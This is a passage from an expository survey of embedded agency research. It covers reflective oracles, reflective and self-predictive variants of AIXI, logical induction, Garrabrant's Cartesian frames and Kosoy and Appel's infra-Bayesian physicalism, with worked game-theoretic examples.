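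The most probing objection came while the series was still appearing. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, nostalgebraist (2018) argued that no one can reasonably want an AIXI for embedded agents. Theories like Solomonoff's start with a set of practical strategies, such as all computable predictors, then describe an ideal that searches or averages over the whole set. The ideal is too demanding to belong to the set. Any averaging that a real machine can do is already part of some practical strategy, so the ideal adds only what no real machine can do. A strong chess player may make much the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results, but she isn't even approximately following that procedure.

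Part of this objection goes too far, because people get better answers by using Bayes' rule on short lists of hypotheses, even though it is an ideal that nobody can apply in full. But the objection is right about one risk of using AIXI as the standard of understanding, as Demski and Garrabrant do. A theory could explain an ideal Emmy perfectly and still be no guide for the real one.

A commenter replied that the complaint was about limited resources and had little to do with embeddedness. Some worlds can contain agents like AIXI, and researchers had already described some in which several such agents learn to play well against one another. Nostalgebraist accepted that these results were relevant, but pointed out that the sequence says embedded agents need updates that work with limited resources, which is not true of the agents in those worlds. The sequence does use "embedded" to cover both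 being part of the world and having limited computing power. These conditions are separate, since an agent inside its world can have unlimited computing power and one playing a video game from outside can be short of it.

The series also offers no method for resolving the confusions it lists. One admirer praised it as "a list of everything which needs to be figured out", and the forum's wiki entry on embedded agency says it is not a fully formalised research agenda. A defender answered that the value lies in the common theme, because if so many puzzles about agency involve embeddedness, one deep insight into how embedded reasoning works might solve a group of them.

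That hope is reasonable, but it depends on embeddedness causing the puzzles, and it doesn't cause all of them. One puzzle about world-models is the *ontological crisis*, in which an agent finds that the things it values do not appear in its improved picture of the world. As one commenter pointed out, an agent outside its world could face the same crisis. Alexei might care about the characters in his game and then discover that the game contains only pixels. He could not use a theory of how Emmy fits into her world to decide what to care about next.

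## Can an agent be made of the same stuff as its world?

AIXI has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI, because such a world is not computable. This is a serious gap, since an agent inside its world may well meet others as capable as itself. In 2015 MIRI's researchers closed the gap by giving the agent and its world the same kind of computing power, so that a hypothesis about the world could include the agent. They left the exchange of actions and percepts between agent and world unchanged.

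### Why a stronger machine does not help

Solomonoff's method has to work out what each program on its list will print next. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no ordinary program can identify all of them. The method therefore needs a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that reveals whether a given program ever stops. But a halting oracle works only for programs that don't use one, so a predictor that uses one is again missing from its own list. A predictor with a stronger oracle would have the same problem.

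*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that a world containing the predictor can also make its predictions fail. The world can query the predictor and output whichever bit it rates less likely. The paper adds that someone could do this to a real predictor. No device that gives a fixed answer about every program can correctly predict a program that queries the device about its own output and then returns the opposite.

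### A device that may answer at random

The solution was a device that sometimes answers at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider machines that can toss coins and put questions to an oracle. Each question names a machine $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ returns 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The machine $M$ may itself consult the same oracle. If $O(M,p)$ is the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, a *reflective oracle* has to obey two rules:

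$$P(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad P(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0$$

When the probability is exactly $p$, neither rule applies, and the oracle may give either answer with any odds.

This freedom is enough to avoid the paradox. Let $M$ be the machine that queries the oracle about whether $M$ will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $M$ returns 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ is above one half, the first rule forces the answer 1, so $q = 1$ and $1-q = 0$. If $1-q$ is below one half, the second rule forces the answer 0, so $q = 0$ and $1-q = 1$. Both cases are contradictions. This leaves $q = 0.5$, which breaks neither rule. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same argument gives $q = 0.7$.

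A single oracle has to obey the rules for all machines at once, including machines that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, using a fixed-point theorem of the kind used to prove that games have equilibria. Their proof covers machines that may run forever. If a machine returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops, the oracle may treat the machine's probability of returning 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.7.

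### Matching pennies

An agent can use the oracle to make its whole decision with one question. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $E$ be a machine that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

The probability that $E$ returns 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is 1 and action 0 if it is 0. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, which does not make the agent's choice any worse.

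In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two ordinary programs that could predict each other perfectly would have no consistent way to play. If the first were going to play heads, the second would play tails, so the first should switch to tails, and so on. The programs also couldn't predict each other by running each other's code, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

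Two players with a reflective oracle do have a consistent way to play. Let $p$ be the probability that the first plays heads and $q$ the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability $q$ by playing heads and $1-q$ by playing tails. If $q$ is above one half, the oracle makes the first player choose heads for certain. The second player's best reply is then tails, so $q$ is 0, a contradiction. If $q$ is below one half, the first player chooses tails for certain, the second replies with heads, and $q$ is 1, again a contradiction. So $q$ is one half, and $p$ must be too, since otherwise the second player would have a definite best reply and $q$ would be 0 or 1. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from any intention of the players to randomise.

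This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. Standard game theory lists the players separately, as if they were special objects, but here the other player is an ordinary part of the environment, like a rock or a cloud.

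The oracle solves part of the players' coordination problem. If two drivers have to keep to the same side of the road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Which one they reach depends on the oracle, which is fixed before either driver starts to reason.

These agents also keep part of the dualism. The number $u(a)$ is what the agent could expect if something replaced its output with $a$ and changed nothing else directly. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 brings 20 dollars and action 1 brings 15, and the agent chooses action 0. It avoids the five-and-ten problem, but only because its designers gave it a function from actions to outcomes, which Emmy lacks. The agent also defects against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because replacing its own output would not change the copy's, so Yudkowsky's objection from 2003 still applies.

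### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles to rebuild Solomonoff induction. Each hypothesis is a machine that reads the bits so far, may consult the oracle, and returns the next bit. Since some of these machines never stop, the predictor replaces each one with a version that does. The replacement uses the oracle to check whether the original returns 1 with a probability above 0.5, then tosses a coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails, it moves the threshold to 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after a no and repeats the process, halving the step each time. For a machine that returns 1 with probability 0.8, the answers run yes, yes, no, no, yes, yes and so on. The replacement therefore returns 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + …, which adds up to 0.8.

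To make a prediction, the reflective version picks a machine at random, favouring short ones. It computes the probability that this machine would have produced the data so far, and keeps the machine with that probability. Otherwise it picks again. Once it keeps a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit. The procedure is itself a machine that consults the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses.

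Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the predictor's probabilities converge to the correct ones in every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. One such environment always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Each bit in that environment has a probability of one half.

Reflective AIXI also chooses actions, much as AIXI does. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one of them, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium. Unlike AIXI, it has no more computing power than its world, and realisability holds even when that world contains agents as powerful as itself. But it still affects the world only through its actions, and nothing in the world can change how it chooses them. Summarising this work for other researchers in *Forum Digest*, jessicata (2015) called reflective oracles a useful model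 but not a complete solution to naturalized induction.

### A grain of truth

A Bayesian player has a *grain of truth* if it gives the other players' actual strategies some probability above zero. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game who have a grain of truth and act optimally on their beliefs will come close to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to whatever a player may believe about the set.

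It is easy to find a small set of strategies that contains the best reply to any belief about which member a player faces. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may fall outside it. AIXI has the same problem, which is typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers.

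Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the optimal strategies for players who are uncertain about which members of the set they face. Earlier theorems that seemed to rule out such a set do not apply to it, because they assumed that a deterministic strategy in the set could roughly imitate each randomised one, and this set contains randomised strategies for which that is impossible.

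They also showed how to approximate the oracle, which the first existence proof had not done. At stage $k$, a program makes a table of answers to the first $k$ questions, rounding each probability to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether the table breaks a rule. If the table passes, the program extends it to the next question with finer rounding. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program eventually stops revising its choice at that stage, though nobody can tell which revision is the last.

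This makes the oracle limit-computable. Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable too, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that it is not. A version whose expected reward is slightly below the best possible is limit-computable. Making the agent of the same stuff as its world therefore also made it easier to approximate, at least in principle.

The guarantee gets weaker when the players do not know what game they are in. Suppose the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. Both could do better, the first by always playing heads and the second by learning the pattern, but dogmatic priors can keep both from ever trying.

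Leike and colleagues restore convergence with *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore more than a pure Bayesian would. In any computable game, agents that do this eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know at first that there are other players.

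The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which each player knows the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives that proof, and the players need not know that the others are Bayesian. The result is surprising because a Bayesian never has to randomise, yet these players end up close to equilibria that may require randomising.

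Wyeth and colleagues also say that assuming all the players use the same oracle is hard to justify in general. They consider the assumption sensible for an agent that predicts both itself and its environment, and suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI plans by assuming that it will take the best available action in every future cycle. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, describes an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its future actions instead. They were more interested in efficiency than in embeddedness. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero use a lot of computation to search through future moves, and they train a network to predict what the search will recommend. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces the search with prediction.

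It has a mixture of environments, $\xi$, and a separate mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which it updates on its own past actions. After a history $h$, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The formula has only one maximum, so the agent optimises nothing but its current action. Each choice is at least as good as the behaviour the agent predicted, and the predictions then adjust to the better choices.

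This could help with the rewired hardware in the first section, where AIXI wrongly assumed that it could return to action A after taking B. If Self-AIXI has learned from similar episodes that it always outputs B after taking B, it values B at 2. If it also expects to keep choosing A after taking A, it values A at 3, so it takes A. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

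Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Their proof requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies the agent considers, but they give no set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to provide one. The proof also needs a technical condition on actions that the agent does not take. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

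Wyeth illustrates the problem with an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but once in the water the swimmer could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, drowning is worth −100 and staying put is worth 0. If the swimmer expects to sink with a probability of 10 per cent, jumping in is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the swimmer stays put and never finds out that they would have swum. AIXI would plan to swim, but an agent that assumes it will follow its plan cannot consider that something might interfere with its future choices.

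*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that Self-AIXI should sometimes act at random, and proves that its performance then gets close to the best possible without the disputed condition. Acting at random eventually makes the agent try actions it would otherwise avoid, but some of those actions may destroy it. Theorems of this kind usually compare an agent's prospects with the best available from its current situation, so an agent that has already ruined its chances can still count as optimal. Catt and colleagues mention that agents meeting some of the stricter standards are certain to die.

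Self-AIXI drops the assumption that the agent controls all its future actions. It still separates agent and world in its beliefs, because its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment.

### Predicting agent and world together

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a group that works mostly at Google and includes Hutter, removed this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and predicts the agent's actions and percepts together. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also do this, but none of them describes Joint AIXI's own actions correctly. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to include the agent's behaviour among the hypotheses.

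An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about other agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the second section, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent that assigns probability $s$ to the other player making the same choice expects $2s$ from cooperating and $s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $s$ is above three quarters. For an exact copy $s$ is 1, so the agent cooperates. It can therefore meet Yudkowsky's challenge, which reflective AIXI could not.

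The preference for short programs also makes the agent expect others to resemble it. Suppose describing one agent takes 100 bits. Two unrelated agents then take 200 bits, while two copies take 100 plus perhaps 10 to describe the duplication. If two universes are otherwise the same, the one with the copies starts with $2^{90}$ times as much weight as the one with unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

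They also prove that these agents converge towards what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because an agent's beliefs may be wrong about what would follow from a choice it never makes. The agents also reason by evidential decision theory, under which someone in the example of the cat-loving parasite would choose not to pet a kitten so as to avoid bad news.

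A few months earlier, Wyeth had described a close relative that he calls self-reflective AIXI. It applies reflective Solomonoff induction to actions and percepts together, and plans one step ahead. His example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms may flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it never predicts its own decisions. Self-reflective AIXI does predict its decisions, so it can learn what happens to it in those rooms, provided that a machine with the oracle can compute the interference and every action keeps some minimum probability.

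Self-reflective AIXI gives every finite history a probability above zero, so it avoids the division by zero that the agent in the five-and-ten problem faced. Wyeth leaves open what happens as the probability of an action approaches zero. He also tried to prove that the agent does almost as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but has since marked the proof as broken.

He also found that, with a reflective oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the agent predicts itself and the world together or separately. Each method gives any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Self-AIXI can therefore learn, approximately, that it is part of its world. But Meulemans and colleagues call joint prediction a crucial departure. Both views can be right, because the fixed fraction limits how much the two methods' predictions differ over a long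 history but still lets them differ greatly at the start. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, the agent has only its initial beliefs to go on.

Both of these agents treat their own behaviour as part of the world and can learn that something interferes with that behaviour. They still alternate between acting on the world and receiving percepts from it, and have unlimited time to think.

### A reasoner too small to know what follows from its beliefs

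Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. Because the oracle is limit-computable, a program can approximate the agent and improve the approximation for as long as it runs. But the agent itself is still computationally unbounded, which they consider a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Wyeth no longer thinks the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limited computing power, since an agent like AIXI would never need a calculator or a scratchpad.

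Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledged in 2015 that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They said real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. Garrabrant and four colleagues published a theory of this kind of uncertainty in *Logical Induction* in 2016.

*Logical Induction* describes a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Every day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences. The traders are programs that buy and sell according to the prices. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only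 a limited amount.

For example, suppose the reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 0.3 before it has had time to calculate the digits. If about a tenth of these sentences are true, a trader who sells the shares gains an average of 0.2 dollars on each one and can keep doing so forever. The prices must therefore approach 0.1, unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

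Garrabrant and his colleagues construct a computable logical inductor. It learns patterns among provable sentences long before it could prove each one, and it comes to have accurate beliefs about its own prices. For sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below one half", the price on day $n$ approaches one half as $n$ grows, much as a reflective oracle answers the contrary machine with even odds.

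Unlike AIXI and its reflective versions, a logical inductor isn't assumed to know everything that follows from its beliefs. But it only forms beliefs and does not choose actions. It is also far too slow to use, and its guarantees do not specify how soon its prices become good. Wyeth complains that the best current proposals for handling this kind of uncertainty beat every polynomial-time method but take exponential time themselves. The reasoner therefore again has more computing power than everything it has to outperform, an advantage that reflective oracles had removed from AIXI.

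## Can the line between agent and world be derived instead of assumed?

Reflective oracles let an agent have hypotheses about itself, but a theorist still decides in advance what counts as an action and what counts as a percept. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote "Embedded Agency" with Abram Demski, tried to derive these notions from something simpler, a set of possible worlds. He treats each division into agent and environment as one of many ways to look at that set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel leave the division out of the agent's hypotheses, so the agent has to locate itself in the universe it describes.

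### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) opened a series of posts about his theory. A *Cartesian frame* over a set of possible worlds $W$ has three parts:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

$A$ is the set of the agent's options and $E$ is the set of the environment's. The dot is an evaluation function, which gives the world $a \cdot e$ that results from options $a$ and $e$. A world may be an entire history, in which case an option may be a plan for a whole lifetime. Garrabrant avoids calling the options "outputs" because he wants to derive outputs, inputs and time from the frame.

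A frame resembles the table of a two-player game, with worlds in the cells instead of payoffs. It treats agent and environment alike, so swapping the table's rows and columns swaps their roles. Mathematicians already studied these structures as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant's contribution was to interpret them as descriptions of agency.

The main example in Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. There are four worlds: $ur$ (umbrella, rain), $us$ (umbrella, sun), $nr$ (no umbrella, rain) and $ns$ (no umbrella, sun). If she has to decide without seeing the weather, her frame has only the first two rows of this table. If she can look outside first, it has all four.

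| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | $ur$ | $us$ |
| Carry none | $nr$ | $ns$ |
| Carry one only if it rains | $ur$ | $ns$ |
| Carry one only if it is sunny | $nr$ | $us$ |

The agent can *ensure* a property of the world if some row has that property in every column. She can *prevent* it if some row lacks it in every column, and she *controls* it if she can do both. With only the first two rows, she controls whether she has an umbrella but not whether it rains, since each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

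With all four rows, she also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather. The third row makes it match in both columns, and the fourth prevents a match in both. In Garrabrant's theory, neither pair of rows is more basic than the other. It may seem natural to regard the first two as her real actions and the other two as policies built from them, but one could equally start with "match the weather" and "don't match it" as the basic actions.

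What the agent can observe also depends on which options she has. She *observes* a property if, for any two of her options, she has a third that gives the same result as the first whenever the property holds and the same result as the second whenever it doesn't. She can't observe the rain with two rows, because "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" is missing. The table with four rows contains every such combination, so she can observe it there.

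An agent can never both control and observe the same property. Suppose she controls a property $S$, so that one of her options, $a_0$, makes $S$ true in every environment and another, $a_1$, makes it false in every environment. If she could also observe $S$, she would have an option that acts like $a_1$ when $S$ is true and like $a_0$ when $S$ is false. If she takes this option in some environment and $S$ is true, the outcome must be the one $a_1$ would produce, in which $S$ is false. If $S$ is false, the outcome must be the one $a_0$ would produce, in which $S$ is true. Both cases are contradictions, so she can't have this option, just as she can't carry an umbrella exactly when she isn't carrying one.

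The proof needs only that the environment has at least one option. Garrabrant takes the result as a hint that time may be derivable from a frame, since the facts an agent can observe seem to come before the facts she can control. Rohin Shah, summarising the theory in his newsletter, illustrates this with chess. At the start of a game, White's options are complete strategies. Black's first move is not observable, because White's first move cannot depend on it. If White's first move is treated as part of the environment, the rest of White's strategy can depend on Black's reply, so that reply becomes observable. Repeating this for each move gives a sequence of frames in which White gradually loses control over moves and gains observations.

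The definitions have some odd consequences. An agent with only one option observes everything, because any policy that combines her options is just that option. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may strike before the agent is born, which adds a column in which every row leads to the same world. She can still ensure that she has an umbrella if there is no meteor, but she no longer controls whether she has one, because she cannot ensure that she will exist to carry it. She also counts as observing the meteor, although she doesn't exist in the world where it strikes, so "observe" means something weaker here than having a sensation. Still, the frame can represent a world without the agent, which Hutter's original formula for AIXI could not.

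### Moving the line

Much of the theory concerns how different frames over the same worlds relate to each other. In Shah's example, Alice and Bob can each press a big red button. As a team, they control whether anyone presses it. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment, so she can ensure that someone presses the button by pressing it herself, but she cannot ensure that no one does. Alice is then a *subagent* of the team. AIXI and ordinary game theory have trouble describing an agent inside another agent because they use a fixed division of the world into separate players.

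The line can also be drawn within a single mind. Suppose Alice chooses between cooking and eating out, and then chooses a recipe or a restaurant. *Externalizing* the first choice makes it part of the environment. The remaining agent is the part of Alice that carries out whichever plan it receives. *Internalizing* the choice restores the original Alice. But internalizing does not always undo externalizing. Externalizing the weather changes nothing, because the weather was already outside Alice, but internalizing it afterwards produces an agent that can decide whether it rains.

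The level of detail matters too. Alice's and Bob's separate frames determine the team's frame if the worlds record who pressed the button, but not if they record only whether someone did, because the frames then leave open whether a third person might press it. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) connect this to Savage's difficulty with small worlds, which is that the best act in a simplified problem may not be the best in a more detailed one. They hope that a precise way of moving between levels of description will help with this difficulty, but they do not claim to have solved it.

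None of this determines which frames describe real agents. Shah applies the definitions to the Earth's atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. The atmosphere can then ensure some properties of the climate and prevent others. He picked the example because it is unnatural, and he warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Garrabrant's theory derives inputs, outputs and something like time from the line between agent and world, and describes what happens when that line moves, but the theorist still has to decide where to draw it.

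That decision can settle the hard part of a problem. Garrabrant and his two co-authors describe Newcomb's problem with the columns "the million is there" and "the million is not there". In this frame, the agent can neither ensure nor prevent the million being there. If the predictor is perfect, one could also draw a frame with the single column "the predictor is right", in which the agent controls what is in the box. Both frames fit the definition, and the theory, like Savage's, has no rule for choosing between them.

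According to the introductory post, the theory's most basic building block is the assumption that "an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions". Shah concludes from this that Cartesian frames do not apply directly to deterministic physical laws, because they model what agency looks like from the inside. A frame also starts with the function from actions to outcomes that the agent in the five-and-ten problem lacked.

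### Dividing objects and factoring possibilities

Two years later, Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) distinguished two things that people mean by drawing a line around an agent. A *boundary* divides the world's basic objects, such as atoms or the cells of the Game of Life, into those inside the agent and those outside it. A *frame* factors the world's possible states, describing each one as a combination of a state of the agent and a state of everything else.

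A boundary always gives a frame. A world of three cells, each on or off, has $2^3 = 8$ states. Drawing the agent's boundary around one cell factors these into 2 states of the agent and 4 of the environment. But not every frame comes from a boundary. The four states of a two-cell world can be factored into "is the first cell on?" and "do the two cells match?", because each pair of answers picks out exactly one state. The second question depends on both cells, so no line between the cells produces this frame.

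Garrabrant prefers frames because the world does not come already divided into the right objects. One can roughly list the atoms of an animal, but not those of a gene, a meme or an algorithm. He expects such informational organisms to gain power relative to physical ones. Even an animal is hard to confine to a list of atoms if something in its environment predicts what it will do, which is the difficulty Newcomb's predictor raised for fixed channels.

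Real boundaries also have thickness. Garrabrant counts a thick boundary, such as a skin, as part of both the inside and the outside. The two sides are then not independent, because the skin must be in the same state in both. But once that state is fixed, any possible inside can occur with any possible outside. Maintaining the boundary means preserving this independence. Information about the inside does not leak out, which he compares to privacy, and events outside do not control the inside, which he compares to free will.

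Andrew Critch, whose posts about boundaries had prompted the discussion, accepted the distinction but disliked the terms. He wanted "boundary" to include social boundaries, which are hard to express as a division of particles, and suggested "partition" and "factorization" for the two ideas. Garrabrant agreed and said he was not happy with any of the language in his post. Another reader thought Critch wanted a condition that something must meet to be an agent, which a gas in thermal equilibrium should fail. Garrabrant, the reader thought, wanted a general language for describing the world, which has to work for the gas too.

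Garrabrant had also become less confident that there is one correct way to factor the world. In 2021 he followed Cartesian frames with *finite factored sets*, a theory that starts from a set of possible worlds and the ways to factor it into independent parts. The theory was largely an attempt to find the one true underlying factorization. By 2022 he thought it would not be that simple, and that one might need several frames at once with no common set of parts beneath them.

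### A description from no one's viewpoint

Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, and Appel published *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a formal theory of naturalized induction, in late 2021. Kosoy explained it without most of the mathematics in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

The "infra-Bayesian" part addresses the failure of realisability. Instead of the single probability distribution of an ordinary Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of possible distributions, which it does not rank. It chooses the action whose worst expected result within the set is best. Suppose the chance of heads may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The worst expected value of a bet that pays 1 on heads is 0.3, so the agent prefers a certain 0.4. A Bayesian who averaged the range to 0.5 would take the bet. If the truth lies anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least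 the value it calculated, even without an exact hypothesis about the truth.

The set lets the agent describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In Kosoy's example, the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a learnable pattern, but the agent has no hypothesis that describes the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian who assumes that the odd bits are fair coin tosses may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, because errors about the odd bits disturb all its beliefs. An infra-Bayesian can learn the pattern without assuming anything about the odd bits.

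"Physicalism" refers to how the hypotheses describe the world. AIXI can use a theory of physics as a hypothesis only after someone adds a link, like Bensinger's bridge hypotheses, from quantum fields or particles to the agent's percepts. Kosoy objects that this link is far more complicated than the physics, which undermines the reason for preferring simple hypotheses.

She also thinks that describing the world in terms of percepts makes absurd hypotheses look reasonable. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes. This exception is easy to describe in terms of percepts. If it takes 10 bits, the hypothesis starts with $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth, of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing that happens before the towel lands can reduce this share. A description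 in terms of physics would have to single out one camera among everything in the universe. If that takes 1,000 bits, the share is $2^{-1000}$.

Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses therefore describe the universe from no one's viewpoint. Each is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The agent may be uncertain about both, and its uncertainty about one can depend on its uncertainty about the other. For example, if somebody runs a program on a computer, the agent may not know the program's output or the number that will appear on the screen, but it believes the two are the same.

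This connection provides a test for whether the universe *runs* a program. The test compares what the agent predicts the physical world would look like if the program output 0 with what it predicts if the program output 1. If the two predictions have nothing in common, the universe runs the program, and if they are identical, the agent has no reason to think it does. If they partly overlap, the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 1 minus the probability they share. For example, suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The predictions share 0.2 of the probability for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.3 in all, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7.

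The agent finds itself by applying the test to its own source code, which a program can obtain by a standard trick. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes that its code, given a red room as input, would raise the left hand, and then that it would raise the right. If the universe described by the hypothesis looks different in the two cases, that universe runs the agent's code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. If the agent has already seen one, this counts in favour of the hypothesis. Hypotheses on which the agent never exists have no bearing on what it should do. The agent can therefore use evolution to help explain why it exists, whereas AIXI has no way to reason about anything before its first percept.

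On Kosoy's theory, the universe either runs the agent's code on a given input or doesn't, and the number of copies makes no difference. She thinks that number is not well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors counts as one copy or two.

The theory also suggests an answer to the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent could prove what it would do. The agent still needs to know its own code, but Kosoy and Appel require the hypothesis to leave open what that code will return. The agent can then consider each possible output by keeping only the distributions that agree with that output.

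Part of the old line between agent and world remains in the agent's program, however. Like AIXI, the program takes a history of observations and actions as input and returns an action, although nothing in the physics marks out these inputs and outputs.

The agent also has to trust its memory to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore have it treat a choice as its own only if the universe ran its code at every earlier step and each recorded action is one the code would have chosen. This protects it from somebody who simulates it with false memories. But the condition also fails when something like Wyeth's electrode changes the agent's output, because the record then contains an action that the code did not choose. The agent then stops treating its later choices as under its control. A physicalist agent can describe damage to its own hardware as part of the world, but the theory does not yet guarantee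 sensible behaviour afterwards.

Kosoy thinks some puzzles about embedded agents can be studied without giving up the boundary. She told Filan that researchers can use infra-Bayesian agents that still have separate inputs and outputs to begin to study self-improvement, uncertainty about mathematics, and games between agents who read each other's code. In her view, physicalism matters when the prior matters, as in questions about bridge hypotheses or agents in other universes. This counts against the hope that one insight into embeddedness would solve most of the problems on Demski and Garrabrant's list.

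### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent cannot define its goals by its percepts. Kosoy and Appel instead define them by which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. The agent can then care about a person it never sees, as Dai had wanted in 2002, provided it regards that person as a computation. But an agent that wants paperclips has to want the universe to run a simulation of some physics that contains paperclips, and it values a simulated paperclip as much as a steel one. When Filan asked about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one, Kosoy agreed that such an agent's goals could hardly distinguish them.

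The original theory restricted these goals much further. Under the *monotonicity principle*, running more programs can never make things worse for the agent. Suppose it cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. Having both must be at least as good as having only one, and having only one must be at least as good as having neither. More generally, the agent cannot prefer that a program not run, even if that program is a person in agony.

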